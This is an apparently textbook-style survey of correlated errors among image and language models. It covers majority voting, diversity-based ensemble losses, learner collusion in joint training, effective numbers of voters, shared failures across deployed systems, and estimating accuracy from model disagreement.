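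| How the errors overlap | Missed by all three | Missed by exactly two | Missed by exactly one | κ of each pair | Majority vote | Ideal selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8 | 96 | 384 | 0 | 89.6% | 99.2% |
| Partly shared, always by all three | 120 | 0 | 240 | 0.5 | 88% | 88% |
| Partly shared, mostly by two | 40 | 240 | 0 | 0.5 | 72% | 96% |
| Fully shared | 200 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80% | 80% |

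Every pair in the two middle rows has a κ of 0.5, but the vote is eight points better than its members in one row and eight points worse in the other. The vote does worse when two wrong members often outvote a right one. If P₂ is the share of photographs that both members of a pair miss, and P₃ the share that all three miss, the vote's error rate is 3P₂ − 2P₃. The members' accuracies and κ determine P₂ but not P₃, so they aren't enough to predict what a vote will gain.

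The table assumes that when two members are wrong, they predict the same label. If they predict different wrong labels, the vote is a three-way tie and the ensemble may still pick the right answer.

When models differ only in their random seed, voting helps on photographs that most runs get right and hurts on those that most runs get wrong. If a photograph's error rate ε is 0.3, a majority vote of three runs misclassifies it 22% of the time, compared with 78% if ε is 0.7.

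### Average loss minus diversity

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, split an ensemble's loss into two parts. For a correct answer y, members' predictions q₁ to q_m and a combined prediction q̄,

$$\ell(y,\bar q) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(y,q_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(\bar q,q_i)$$

The first term is the members' average loss. The second is their diversity, which measures how far their predictions spread around the combined prediction. Suppose the correct value is 1 and two members predict 0.9 and 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, or 0.13 on average. The combined prediction is 0.7, and each member's prediction is 0.2 away from it, so the diversity is 0.04. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09.

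The equation holds only if the method of combining predictions suits the loss. Squared error requires a plain average. Cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, requires averaging the networks' raw scores before converting them to probabilities.

More diversity lowers an ensemble's loss only if the average loss of its members doesn't rise by as much. Wood and colleagues compared ensembles of small networks with ensembles of larger ones on handwritten digits. The small networks were more diverse, but the larger ones made a better ensemble because each was better on its own.

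When a prediction is scored only as right or wrong, no such split exists. Wood and colleagues prove that the difference between the members' average error and the ensemble's error then always depends on the correct label. Suppose two classifiers answer "husky" and a third answers "malamute". If the dog is a husky, the average error is one third and the majority vote is right. If it is a malamute, the average error is two thirds and the vote is wrong. The members disagree in the same way in both cases, but voting lowers the error in the first and raises it in the second.

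How often one model is right where another is wrong depends on their accuracy, as raw agreement does, so weak models tend to look more diverse. Even independent errors help a vote only if the members are usually right. On a two-class task, three independent classifiers with 40% accuracy each would be right 35% of the time by majority vote.

### Different seeds, architectures and training data

In the earlier comparison by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, adding a second ResNet-50 raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, while adding ALIGN raised it by almost seven.

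Ensembles gain less from changing only the architecture. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) built ensembles of four randomly chosen networks of similar quality, using 92 architectures on ImageNet and 31 on CIFAR-10. At the same average member quality, mixed ensembles generally did slightly better than ensembles of one architecture. Choosing stronger members helped much more, even though strong networks made very similar predictions. The ImageNet comparison is limited because it includes 427 mixed ensembles but only three with a single architecture.

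These results are compatible with the large gain from adding ALIGN. ALIGN is about as accurate as the ResNet-50, so it adds different errors without lowering the models' average accuracy. Abe and colleagues also report that attempts to make large networks more diverse generally fail, but they name extra training data as an exception.

### Training members to disagree

Researchers can also reward disagreement during training. One way is to train all members together on the loss

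$$L_\beta = \text{average member loss} - \beta \times \text{diversity}$$

When β is 0, each member trains independently. When β is 1, the two terms add up to the loss of the ensemble's combined prediction, so training minimises that loss directly. Negative values of β discourage disagreement between members.

Abe and colleagues used this loss to train ensembles of three ResNet-18s on ImageNet. Independent training gave an accuracy of 71.5%. Encouraging disagreement lowered accuracy to 71.1% with a β of 0.5 and to 70.2% with a β of 0.9. Slightly discouraging it, with a β of −0.1, made almost no difference (71.4%).

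Across several datasets and diversity measures, encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. It harmed 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks and made no significant difference to another 29%.

Abe and colleagues attribute this to the confidence of large networks. If every member gives the correct class a probability near 100%, the ensemble can become more diverse only if at least one member lowers that probability. Training can't restrict this change to the photographs that the ensemble would otherwise miss. An ordinary ensemble was already right on most of the test pictures where the reward had increased disagreement. Small networks make fewer confident, correct predictions, so the reward has fewer of them to weaken.

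### Learner collusion

Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, found that setting β to 1 did not work best for any of the eight architectures they tested on ImageNet, even though it trains the ensemble on the loss that researchers care about.

| Ensemble | Trained independently | Trained jointly (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 ResNet-34s | 73.1% | 68.9% |
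| 5 ResNet-18s | 68.1% | 62.7% |
| 3 DenseNets | 70.6% | 60.8% |
| 5 SqueezeNets | 56.3% | 42.7% |

The joint loss depends only on the combined prediction, so it can be low even when the individual members are inaccurate. Suppose the correct value is 10. Members that predict 9 and 11 average to 10, and so do members that predict 4 and 16. The joint loss is zero for both pairs, but the second pair's predictions are far from the correct value and their diversity is 36 times as large. Jeffares and colleagues call these offsetting errors learner collusion. The combined prediction stays accurate only while the errors cancel, which they may not do on new data.

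They looked for the pattern in regression ensembles trained on four tabular datasets. As β approached 1, diversity rose sharply, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. Subtracting a constant offset from each member's predictions, while keeping the ensemble's average prediction the same, typically removed about half of that diversity. Dropping random members also increased the error much more when β was near 1 than when it was lower, as expected if the members were cancelling one another's errors.

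The evidence for offsetting errors in image classifiers is less direct. On CIFAR, jointly trained ensembles had a much larger gap between training and test loss than independently trained ones. Joint training also seems to do the most damage near a β of 1. Five ResNet-18s lost more than five points with full joint training, while the three that Abe and colleagues trained with a β of 0.9 lost 1.3 points. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different training settings.

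### Are ensembles more robust to new photographs?

An ensemble is usually more accurate than its members on both familiar and shifted test sets. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether diversity also gives ensembles extra robustness. It compared them with single models of equal accuracy on the original test set, using the linear trends between original and shifted accuracy described in the previous section. An ensemble with extra robustness would lie above the line for single models.

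The ensembles fell on the same line as single models, both on ImageNet-V2 and on CINIC10, a test set with CIFAR-10's classes but pictures from ImageNet. Lines fitted separately to ensembles and single models had coefficients that differed by at most 1%. Ensembles that mixed four architectures of similar accuracy were also no more robust. An ensemble therefore improves accuracy on new photographs about as much as a better single model would.

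Ensembling and widening a network improve predictions on many of the same pictures. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider network of nearly equal quality. For each picture, they calculated how much each option reduced the squared error in class probabilities relative to a single ResNet-18. The improvements correlated at 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on its replicated test set, about as strongly as those of two equally good ensembles would.

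Disagreement among ensemble members adds little to the members' own uncertainty as a warning that a picture is unfamiliar. Members disagree more on shifted pictures, but when individual members were equally unsure about an original and a shifted picture, they disagreed by about the same amount on both.

In their 2023 follow-up, Abe and colleagues also used CIFAR-10's replicated test set to test the ensembles trained to disagree. Encouraging diversity again helped small networks and hurt large ones. Neither study shows whether an ensemble of an ordinary ImageNet classifier and a model like CLIP would lie above the line, as CLIP itself does on ImageNet-V2.

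### Seventeen models, fewer than three voters

Combining many current models doesn't guarantee many independent answers. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) examined 17 vision-language models, from eight families, that answer short questions about pictures. On 20,001 questions from the VQAv2 test, the models' per-question scores correlated at 0.67 on average within families and 0.53 between them. Some models in the same family are very closely related, such as a single Molmo model used with two different prompts.

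Bugaud summarised the correlations as an effective number of voters. For M models with pairwise correlations r, it equals

$$\frac{M^2}{\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}^2}$$

where the sum also includes each model's correlation of 1 with itself. The result is M for unrelated models and 1 for identical ones. For the 17 models it was 2.86 on VQAv2, 3.59 on questions about text in pictures (TextVQA) and 2.49 on questions that require several steps of reasoning (GQA).

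Correlated errors within families explain only a small part of these low numbers, although Bugaud gives them as the cause. If every pair of models on VQAv2 had the between-family correlation of 0.53, the effective number would still be about 3.1. Most of the dependence is common to all the families, and some of it probably comes from questions that are hard for any model or have doubtful reference answers.

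Bugaud then tried several ways to correct for family size. The ordinary vote in the table already gives more weight to more accurate models.

| Method | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.3% | 82.9% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary weighted vote | 86.7% | 85.9% | 64.0% |
| One vote per family | 86.6% | 85.3% | 64.2% |
| Less weight for large families | 86.9% | 86.1% | 64.3% |
| Trained answer selector | 87.4% | 86.5% | 66.5% |
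| Ideal selector | 95.1% | 94.2% | 83.4% |

Giving each family one vote helped on the 2.5% of VQAv2 questions where the best model was right but the ordinary vote was wrong. Accuracy on those questions rose to 26%, from what was by definition zero. But the method lost 1.5 points on the 48% of questions where the best model and the ordinary vote were both right but the models did not all agree. The loss slightly outweighed the gain, because weak families had as many votes as strong ones.

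A milder correction reduces the weight of models from large families and favours families with at least one strong member. It beat the ordinary vote on all three tests, but by only 0.17 to 0.31 points. The trained selector, which needs labelled examples, gained 0.6 to 2.5 points. It scores each candidate answer by features such as how many models and families gave it and how accurate those models are.

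Even the trained selector closed only about 8% of the gap between the ordinary vote and the ideal selector on VQAv2. That gap overstates what a real system could achieve, because a third of the questions have yes-or-no answers, and on those the ideal selector is right whenever two models disagree, even if they are guessing.

Adding more models from the same family also helped little. Together, the best models from each of the eight families scored 86.6% on VQAv2, almost the same as all 17 models.

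### Medical models with shared parts

The medical networks that Choi and colleagues compared also shared many failures, especially when they had a common origin. Each network had a pretrained encoder with fixed weights, which turned the image into features, and a small final layer trained for the task. Depending on the task, the average correlation between two networks' quality scores was 0.87 to 0.96 for pairs with a common origin and 0.23 to 0.68 for other pairs.

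They then counted a result as a failure if its quality fell in roughly the worst third of all scores, and calculated an effective size for groups of four networks with different encoders:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the average correlation between the members' failures. The average effective size ranged from 1.56 (ρ of roughly 0.5) to 2.92 (ρ of roughly 0.1). An effective size of 1.56 means the share of members that fail varies across images as much as it would with 1.56 independent members.

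This formula differs from Bugaud's, so the two sets of numbers aren't comparable. Applied to the average correlation of the 17 vision-language models on VQAv2, it would give about 1.7 instead of 2.86.

Adapting the encoders to the task can make different networks fail in more similar ways. When Choi and colleagues retrained all the weights to outline the optic cup, a part of the eye, the correlation between networks with different encoders rose from 0.31 to as much as 0.66. The effective size of a group of four fell from 2.42 to 1.65 at the same training setting, but it hardly changed on pictures of polyps. The correlation may have risen because all the networks now learned from the same small set of medical images.

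### Backups and second opinions

A second system is useful only on the cases that the first one gets wrong. If both have a 10% error rate and their κ is 0.6, the formula from the comparison of hard photographs implies that the second system also gets 64% of those cases wrong. If someone notices that the first answer is wrong, the second system could correct the other 36%, compared with 90% if the errors were independent.

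When several systems judge the same people, whether the systems' errors overlap can matter more to those people than how often each system errs. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, imagine three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten excellent candidates. If all three reject the same two, those two get no job. If each company rejects a different pair, all ten candidates have at least two companies willing to hire them.

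Toups and colleagues examined three commercial systems for each of three tasks (recognising facial expressions, spoken commands and the sentiment of texts), using eleven datasets in all. On one set of face pictures, the systems had error rates of 28%, 34% and 39%, and all three failed on 15% of the pictures. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 4%. Across the datasets, the share that all three missed was often about half the best system's error rate, so someone who could try all three and recognise a correct answer would be failed about half as often as with the best system alone. The benefit would be smaller for someone who can't tell which answer is right, as is usually the case for a patient with three conflicting diagnoses.

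In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure shared failures by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if errors were independent. This ratio is about 4 for the face pictures. It is roughly 200 for one set of spoken commands in Toups and colleagues' data, although all three systems failed on only 0.2% of the recordings. When systems are accurate, a high ratio can therefore involve very few people.

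Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether sharing components causes models to fail the same people. They trained models to predict different things about each person, such as whether they have a job and whether they have health insurance. Models trained on the same sample of people generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples, though not in every comparison. The error rates were nearly identical in both cases.

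Sharing a pretrained model had a less predictable effect. On photographs of faces, models built on CLIP shared fewer failures than models trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch picked up more quirks of the face dataset because they had learned from nothing else. Sharing a broad pretrained model may therefore be less harmful than sharing a narrow training set.

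Human second opinions also overlap. Toups and colleagues compared two skin-lesion models with two dermatologists on 656 images with biopsy results. The dermatologists' successes and failures coincided more than the models' did, but the models' joint failures depended on skin tone. On the darkest skin, the two models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independent errors would predict, and on the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference of this kind. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the study had only two models and at most a few hundred images per group.

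Improving one system may not help the people whom every system fails. Amazon's sentiment system made 303 fewer errors on a set of 12,000 Chinese reviews in 2021 than in 2020. It began to classify correctly 78 reviews that both competing systems got wrong, but began to misclassify 78 others that they also got wrong. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues studied, cases that both other systems missed made up 27% of the errors available to correct, but only about 10% of those corrected. Some of these cases may have ambiguous or wrong labels. On one set of faces, the three systems failed together more often when human annotators disagreed about the expression, but they also failed together on some faces that nearly all annotators labeled the same way.

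## Predicting one model's failures from those of others

Overlapping errors make a second model a poor backup, but they also make an untested model's failures easier to predict. A tester may want to know how accurate the model will be on new photographs, which photographs it will miss, or which wrong labels it will give. A method can succeed at one of these forecasts and fail at the others. For example, accuracy on ImageNet is steadily related to accuracy on ImageNet-V2, so a tester can use the first to estimate the second well for a new network, but not to identify which photographs the network will miss.

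### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Measuring accuracy normally requires correct labels, which are expensive to collect for new photographs. In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal found a possible way to estimate accuracy without them. They trained two copies of a network on separate samples of the same kind of data and counted how often the copies labeled a new picture differently. This disagreement rate was nearly equal to each copy's error rate.

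Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of pictures could disagree on anything from none to 20% of them, so their disagreement rate needn't match their error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that the two rates are close even when both networks learn from the same pictures. The table gives the paper's averages for ResNet-18s trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures.

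| What differs between the two networks | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training pictures only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the pictures only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by class-wise calibration. Training runs are calibrated in this sense if the share of runs that choose a class for a picture equals the probability that the class is correct. For example, of the pictures that 70% of runs label "wolf", 70% show wolves.

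Suppose that 70% of runs label each of 100 pictures "wolf" and the other 30% label it "husky". Two runs disagree on such a picture with a probability of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. If 70 of the pictures show wolves and 30 show huskies, an average run misses 30% of the wolves and 70% of the huskies. That is 21 + 21 = 42 pictures, so the error rate is also 42%. If q_k(x) is the share of runs that choose class k for picture x, then

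$$\text{disagreement} = 1-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k q_k(x)^2\Big] = \text{error}$$

where 𝔼 is the average over all pictures. The first equality always holds for independent runs, and the second follows from calibration.

The disagreement rate matches the error rate only on average. In the example, two runs disagree equally often on wolves and huskies, but each run has a 30% chance of missing any given wolf and a 70% chance of missing any given husky. The disagreement rate can therefore estimate the overall error accurately without showing which pictures a run gets wrong.

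### When the runs share too many errors

On ImageNet, models disagree much less often than they err. The disagreement rate was about two thirds of the error rate for the ResNet-50s that D'Amour and colleagues trained, and less than half for their BiT models.

Error consistency helps to explain the shortfall. With only two classes, two runs disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If both have an error rate of m, this happens on a share 2m(1 − m)(1 − κ) of the pictures. For that share to equal m, κ must be

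$$\kappa = 1-\frac{1}{2(1-m)}$$

which is 0.33 at an error rate of 25% and approaches 0.5 as errors become rare. Between seeds on ImageNet, κ is around 0.7, so the runs share too many errors for the estimate to work. With 1,000 classes, two runs can also disagree by giving different wrong labels, but this doesn't make up the difference.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between disagreement and error can't exceed a certain measure of calibration error. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calculating this measure requires the labels testers were trying to do without. In their tests of 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, calibration was worse on pictures that caused more disagreement, and worse overall on CINIC-10, which includes pictures from ImageNet. A tester therefore can't assume that runs calibrated on familiar pictures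 will stay calibrated on new ones.

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50s on one of four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on all four. Disagreement roughly matched error in most combinations, but not when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

Ranking models is easier than estimating their accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports poor calibration on ImageNet-R and on RxRx1, a set of microscope images, but ranking the models by agreement still gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979.

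### Agreement on the line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, get a better estimate by comparing agreement on two test sets. They found that when networks' accuracies on familiar and new pictures fall on a line, the agreement between pairs of networks usually falls on almost the same line. For ImageNet-V2, on the probit scale, the accuracy line has a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, and the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274.

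The agreement line doesn't depend on labels for the new photographs, so a tester can use it in place of the accuracy line:

1. Measure each network's accuracy on familiar, labelled photographs.
2. Count how often each pair of networks gives the same label, on the familiar photographs and on the new ones.
3. Convert these rates to the probit scale and fit a line.
4. Apply the line to each network's accuracy on the familiar photographs.

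For example, an ImageNet accuracy of 76% is 0.706 on the probit scale. The agreement line converts this to 0.972 × 0.706 − 0.274 = 0.412, or an accuracy of 66.0% on ImageNet-V2. The accuracy line gives 64.0%.

A refined version also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the new photographs. The table compares this version's average error, in percentage points, with that of two other methods. The confidence method chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar photographs below it equals the error rate on those photographs, then counts the new photographs below it.

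| New test set | Agreement line | Confidence threshold | Disagreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (replicated CIFAR-10) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from a new hospital) | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras in new places) | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line. Baek and colleagues see an advantage in the two failing together, because a tester without any labels can still see that the agreement points are scattered and distrust the estimate.

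The method doesn't require many separately trained networks. Baek and colleagues also applied it to saved versions of one ResNet-50 from different stages of training, with an average error of 3.6 points on ImageNet-V2. But the agreement line seems to match the accuracy line only for neural networks. The two lines differed for random forests, nearest neighbours and other older methods. Baek and colleagues don't explain why neural networks behave differently, so the method rests only on an observed pattern.

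### Pretrained models that agree too much

Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model can be too similar for this method. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests simple classifiers trained on the fixed features of a CLIP model. On digitally corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, the accuracy estimates were off by 14.6% of the true accuracy when each classifier started from different random weights, and by 37.0% when only the order of the training pictures differed. If the true accuracy were 60%, the errors would be about 9 and 22 percentage points.

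Classifiers that differed only in the order of their training pictures kept agreeing on the corrupted pictures even as their accuracy fell, so the agreement line predicted too small a drop. Training each classifier on a different tenth of the data was hardly better, with an error of 35.9%.

Image models pretrained on different data can follow different accuracy lines, so a single line may not fit them all. The language models in the same experiments shared a line, even when they came from different developers. The method also failed to give reliable estimates for pretrained models used zero-shot.

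### Which photographs a model will miss

The simplest difficulty score for a photograph is the share of other models that miss it. Suppose a tester trains many runs of one recipe, A, and calculates each photograph's error rate ε. If an untested model, B, is about as accurate as A, the share of the variation in B's right and wrong answers that a straight-line forecast from ε can explain is

$$R^2 = \frac{\kappa_{AB}^2}{\kappa_{AA}}$$

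where κ_AB is the error consistency between the two models and κ_AA is the value between two runs of A. The measurements by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues then give the following estimates for scores built from ResNet-50s:

| Model to predict | κ with a ResNet-50 | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | 0.76 | 76% |
| Other architectures | 0.60–0.71 | 47–66% |
| ALIGN, trained on web pictures and text | 0.37 | 18% |

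The figures are approximate because 0.76 comes from a single pair of networks. They also hold only if there are enough runs to know each ε exactly. Even with that many runs, chance in training would make about a quarter of the variation in another ResNet-50's results unpredictable.

Guo's 36 held-out models were wrong 56% of the time on the photographs with checked labels that most of the other 66 classifiers had missed. Always predicting a miss on these photographs would therefore be right only slightly more than half the time.

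Difficulty scores also go out of date. A newly trained ResNet-50 still misclassifies nearly all of ImageNet-A, but the large Perception Encoder misclassifies only 7% of it.

Item response theory, which Jo and colleagues used as a null model, can adjust the forecast to a model's ability. A tester estimates each photograph's difficulty from other models' results, then estimates the new model's ability from a small labelled sample. Suppose a photograph's sensitivity to ability (a) is 1 and a model of ability 1 gets it right half the time. Under Jo and colleagues' bell-curve formula, a model of ability 2 gets it right 84% of the time. This assumes that the models find the same photographs hard, which may be untrue if the difficulty estimates come from only one kind of model.

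In 2021, Baldock and colleagues proposed a score called prediction depth, which is based on a network's internal layers. At each layer, a simple classifier labels the picture by finding the training pictures that produce the most similar activity there. The prediction depth is the first layer from which all these labels match the network's final answer. Networks tend to be more accurate on pictures with a low prediction depth. The score provides more information than whether an answer was right or wrong, but using it to predict another model's failures still requires assuming that the two models process pictures similarly. Hacohen and colleagues found a shared order of learning across networks, which suggests that this assumption is reasonable for similar architectures.

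If the tester can run the new model, its own answers can also help predict its failures. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (*What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, 2026) tested 44 classifiers from ten groups, including supervised, self-supervised and image-text models. They used ImageNet photographs that other researchers had displayed on a screen or printed and then photographed again, under 54 screen conditions and 162 print conditions. They wanted to find which photographs a model would classify correctly in the original but incorrectly in the recapture.

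Wei and colleagues gave each model 18 digitally corrupted versions of each photograph and averaged the probability it assigned to the correct class. Under mild conditions, testing the 20% of photographs with the lowest averages found 67% of the failures on screen recaptures and 45% on prints. Testing the 20% with the lowest model confidence on the original photograph found 58% and 36%, and a random 20% would find 20%. The 45% for prints compares with a maximum of about 64%, because too many prints failed for any 20% of the photographs to include all the failures.

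The score depends on the particular photograph, not just its class. When Wei and colleagues gave each photograph the score of another from the same class, the ranking predicted failures only slightly better than chance. Under the harshest print conditions, where the models failed on 96% of the photographs they had originally classified correctly, even each photograph's own score was almost useless.

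### Which wrong label a model will give

Wei and colleagues also examined whether models are more likely to repeat a wrong label when other models share it. For each mistake a model made on a set of 500 original photographs, they calculated the share of models outside that model's group that gave the same wrong label. They then checked how often the model repeated the label on the recaptures.

| Recapture | At least 75% of other models gave the same wrong label | At most 25% did |
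|---|---|---|
| Screen | 61.5% repeated | 27.1% repeated |
| Print | 18.7% repeated | 6.4% repeated |

The researchers acknowledge that they didn't control for how confident the model was in its answer to the original photograph. A model is probably more likely to repeat a confident answer, and models may also be more confident in the mistakes they share. If so, other models' answers might add nothing to what the model's own probabilities already show.

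The percentages are also based on few photographs. The 16,416 widely shared cases on screen recaptures come from 54 conditions, so they involve only 304 original mistakes. Because most of the 44 models must give the same wrong label in each case, these mistakes probably come from only a dozen or so photographs. Some of these photographs may be mislabeled, in which case the models' shared answer was correct. Wei and colleagues planned a human review of such cases but had not completed it.

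For another 1,476 original mistakes, at most a quarter of the other models gave the same label. Widely shared labels therefore account for at most 17% of all the mistakes. For most of a model's mistakes, the answers of other families don't clearly indicate which label it will give, often because the other models classify the photograph correctly. The experiment also tests whether a model repeats a known mistake, which is easier to predict than the first wrong answer of an untested model.

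### When agreement hides errors

Estimates based on agreement fail when models agree on the wrong answer. Suppose there are two classes and every test set contains 1,000 photographs. On some photographs, each model is right half the time, independently of the others.

| Test set | All models right | Each model right half the time | All models wrong | Disagreement | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
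| Familiar | 800 | 200 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| New, more uncertain photographs | 600 | 400 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| New, more shared failures | 700 | 200 | 100 | 10% | 20% |

Estimating the error rate from disagreement is accurate for the first two sets but gives only half the true rate for the third. The third set replaces 100 photographs that every model got right with 100 that every model gets wrong. These might show wooden planks that every model labels as nails.

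The agreement line also fails on this set. Replacing the 100 photographs doesn't change how often any pair of models agrees, so the agreement points lie exactly on the diagonal and the method predicts no drop in accuracy, even though every model loses ten percentage points. Checking whether the points form a clear line doesn't reveal the failure, because they all lie on the diagonal.

Shared failures may explain why the agreement line slightly overestimates accuracy on ImageNet-V2, by about two points. The share of photographs that all of Guo's 66 classifiers miss is nearly twice as high there as on the original validation set. However, Baek and colleagues, who measured the overestimate, used other networks and didn't test whether shared failures caused it.

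Language models can also be consistently wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave two models several altered versions of finance questions and measured how consistent their answers were. Consistent answers were wrong about 6% of the time and inconsistent ones about 34%, so consistency was a useful sign of accuracy. But because most answers were consistent, they still made up 60% of all wrong answers.

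The two models were both wrong on 282 of 4,264 items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. On 159 of those 282 items, both were consistently wrong. Some of the excess probably comes from questions that are hard for any model, but a tester who relies on agreement will miss these errors whatever their cause.

### Testing a new model

Results from well-tested models are a good guide to the accuracy of a new model on familiar kinds of photographs, and to many of the photographs it will misclassify, if it differs from them only in its seed or in a modest change of architecture. For a model from another family, accuracy is easier to predict than individual errors. Wei and colleagues predicted each model group's accuracy on mild recaptures using a formula fitted to the other nine groups. Predictions based only on accuracy on the original photographs were off by an average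 of 4.9 points for screen recaptures and 6.6 for print recaptures. Adding each model's results on digitally corrupted photographs reduced these average errors to 2.7 and 3.0 points.

The tester needs new labels when the model learned from very different data, when the photographs come from an unfamiliar source, or when specific mistakes matter more than the average. The sample can be fairly small. At an accuracy of 65%, about 360 randomly chosen photographs give an estimate that is off by two percentage points on average. This estimate is about as precise as the agreement line on ImageNet-V2 and doesn't depend on how the models' errors overlap.

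A tester can use older models' answers to help choose which photographs to label, but the sample must include some on which all the models agree. In the example with 100 shared failures, the models all agree on 800 photographs. A random 50 of these would include about six shared failures, with roughly a one in a thousand chance of including none.
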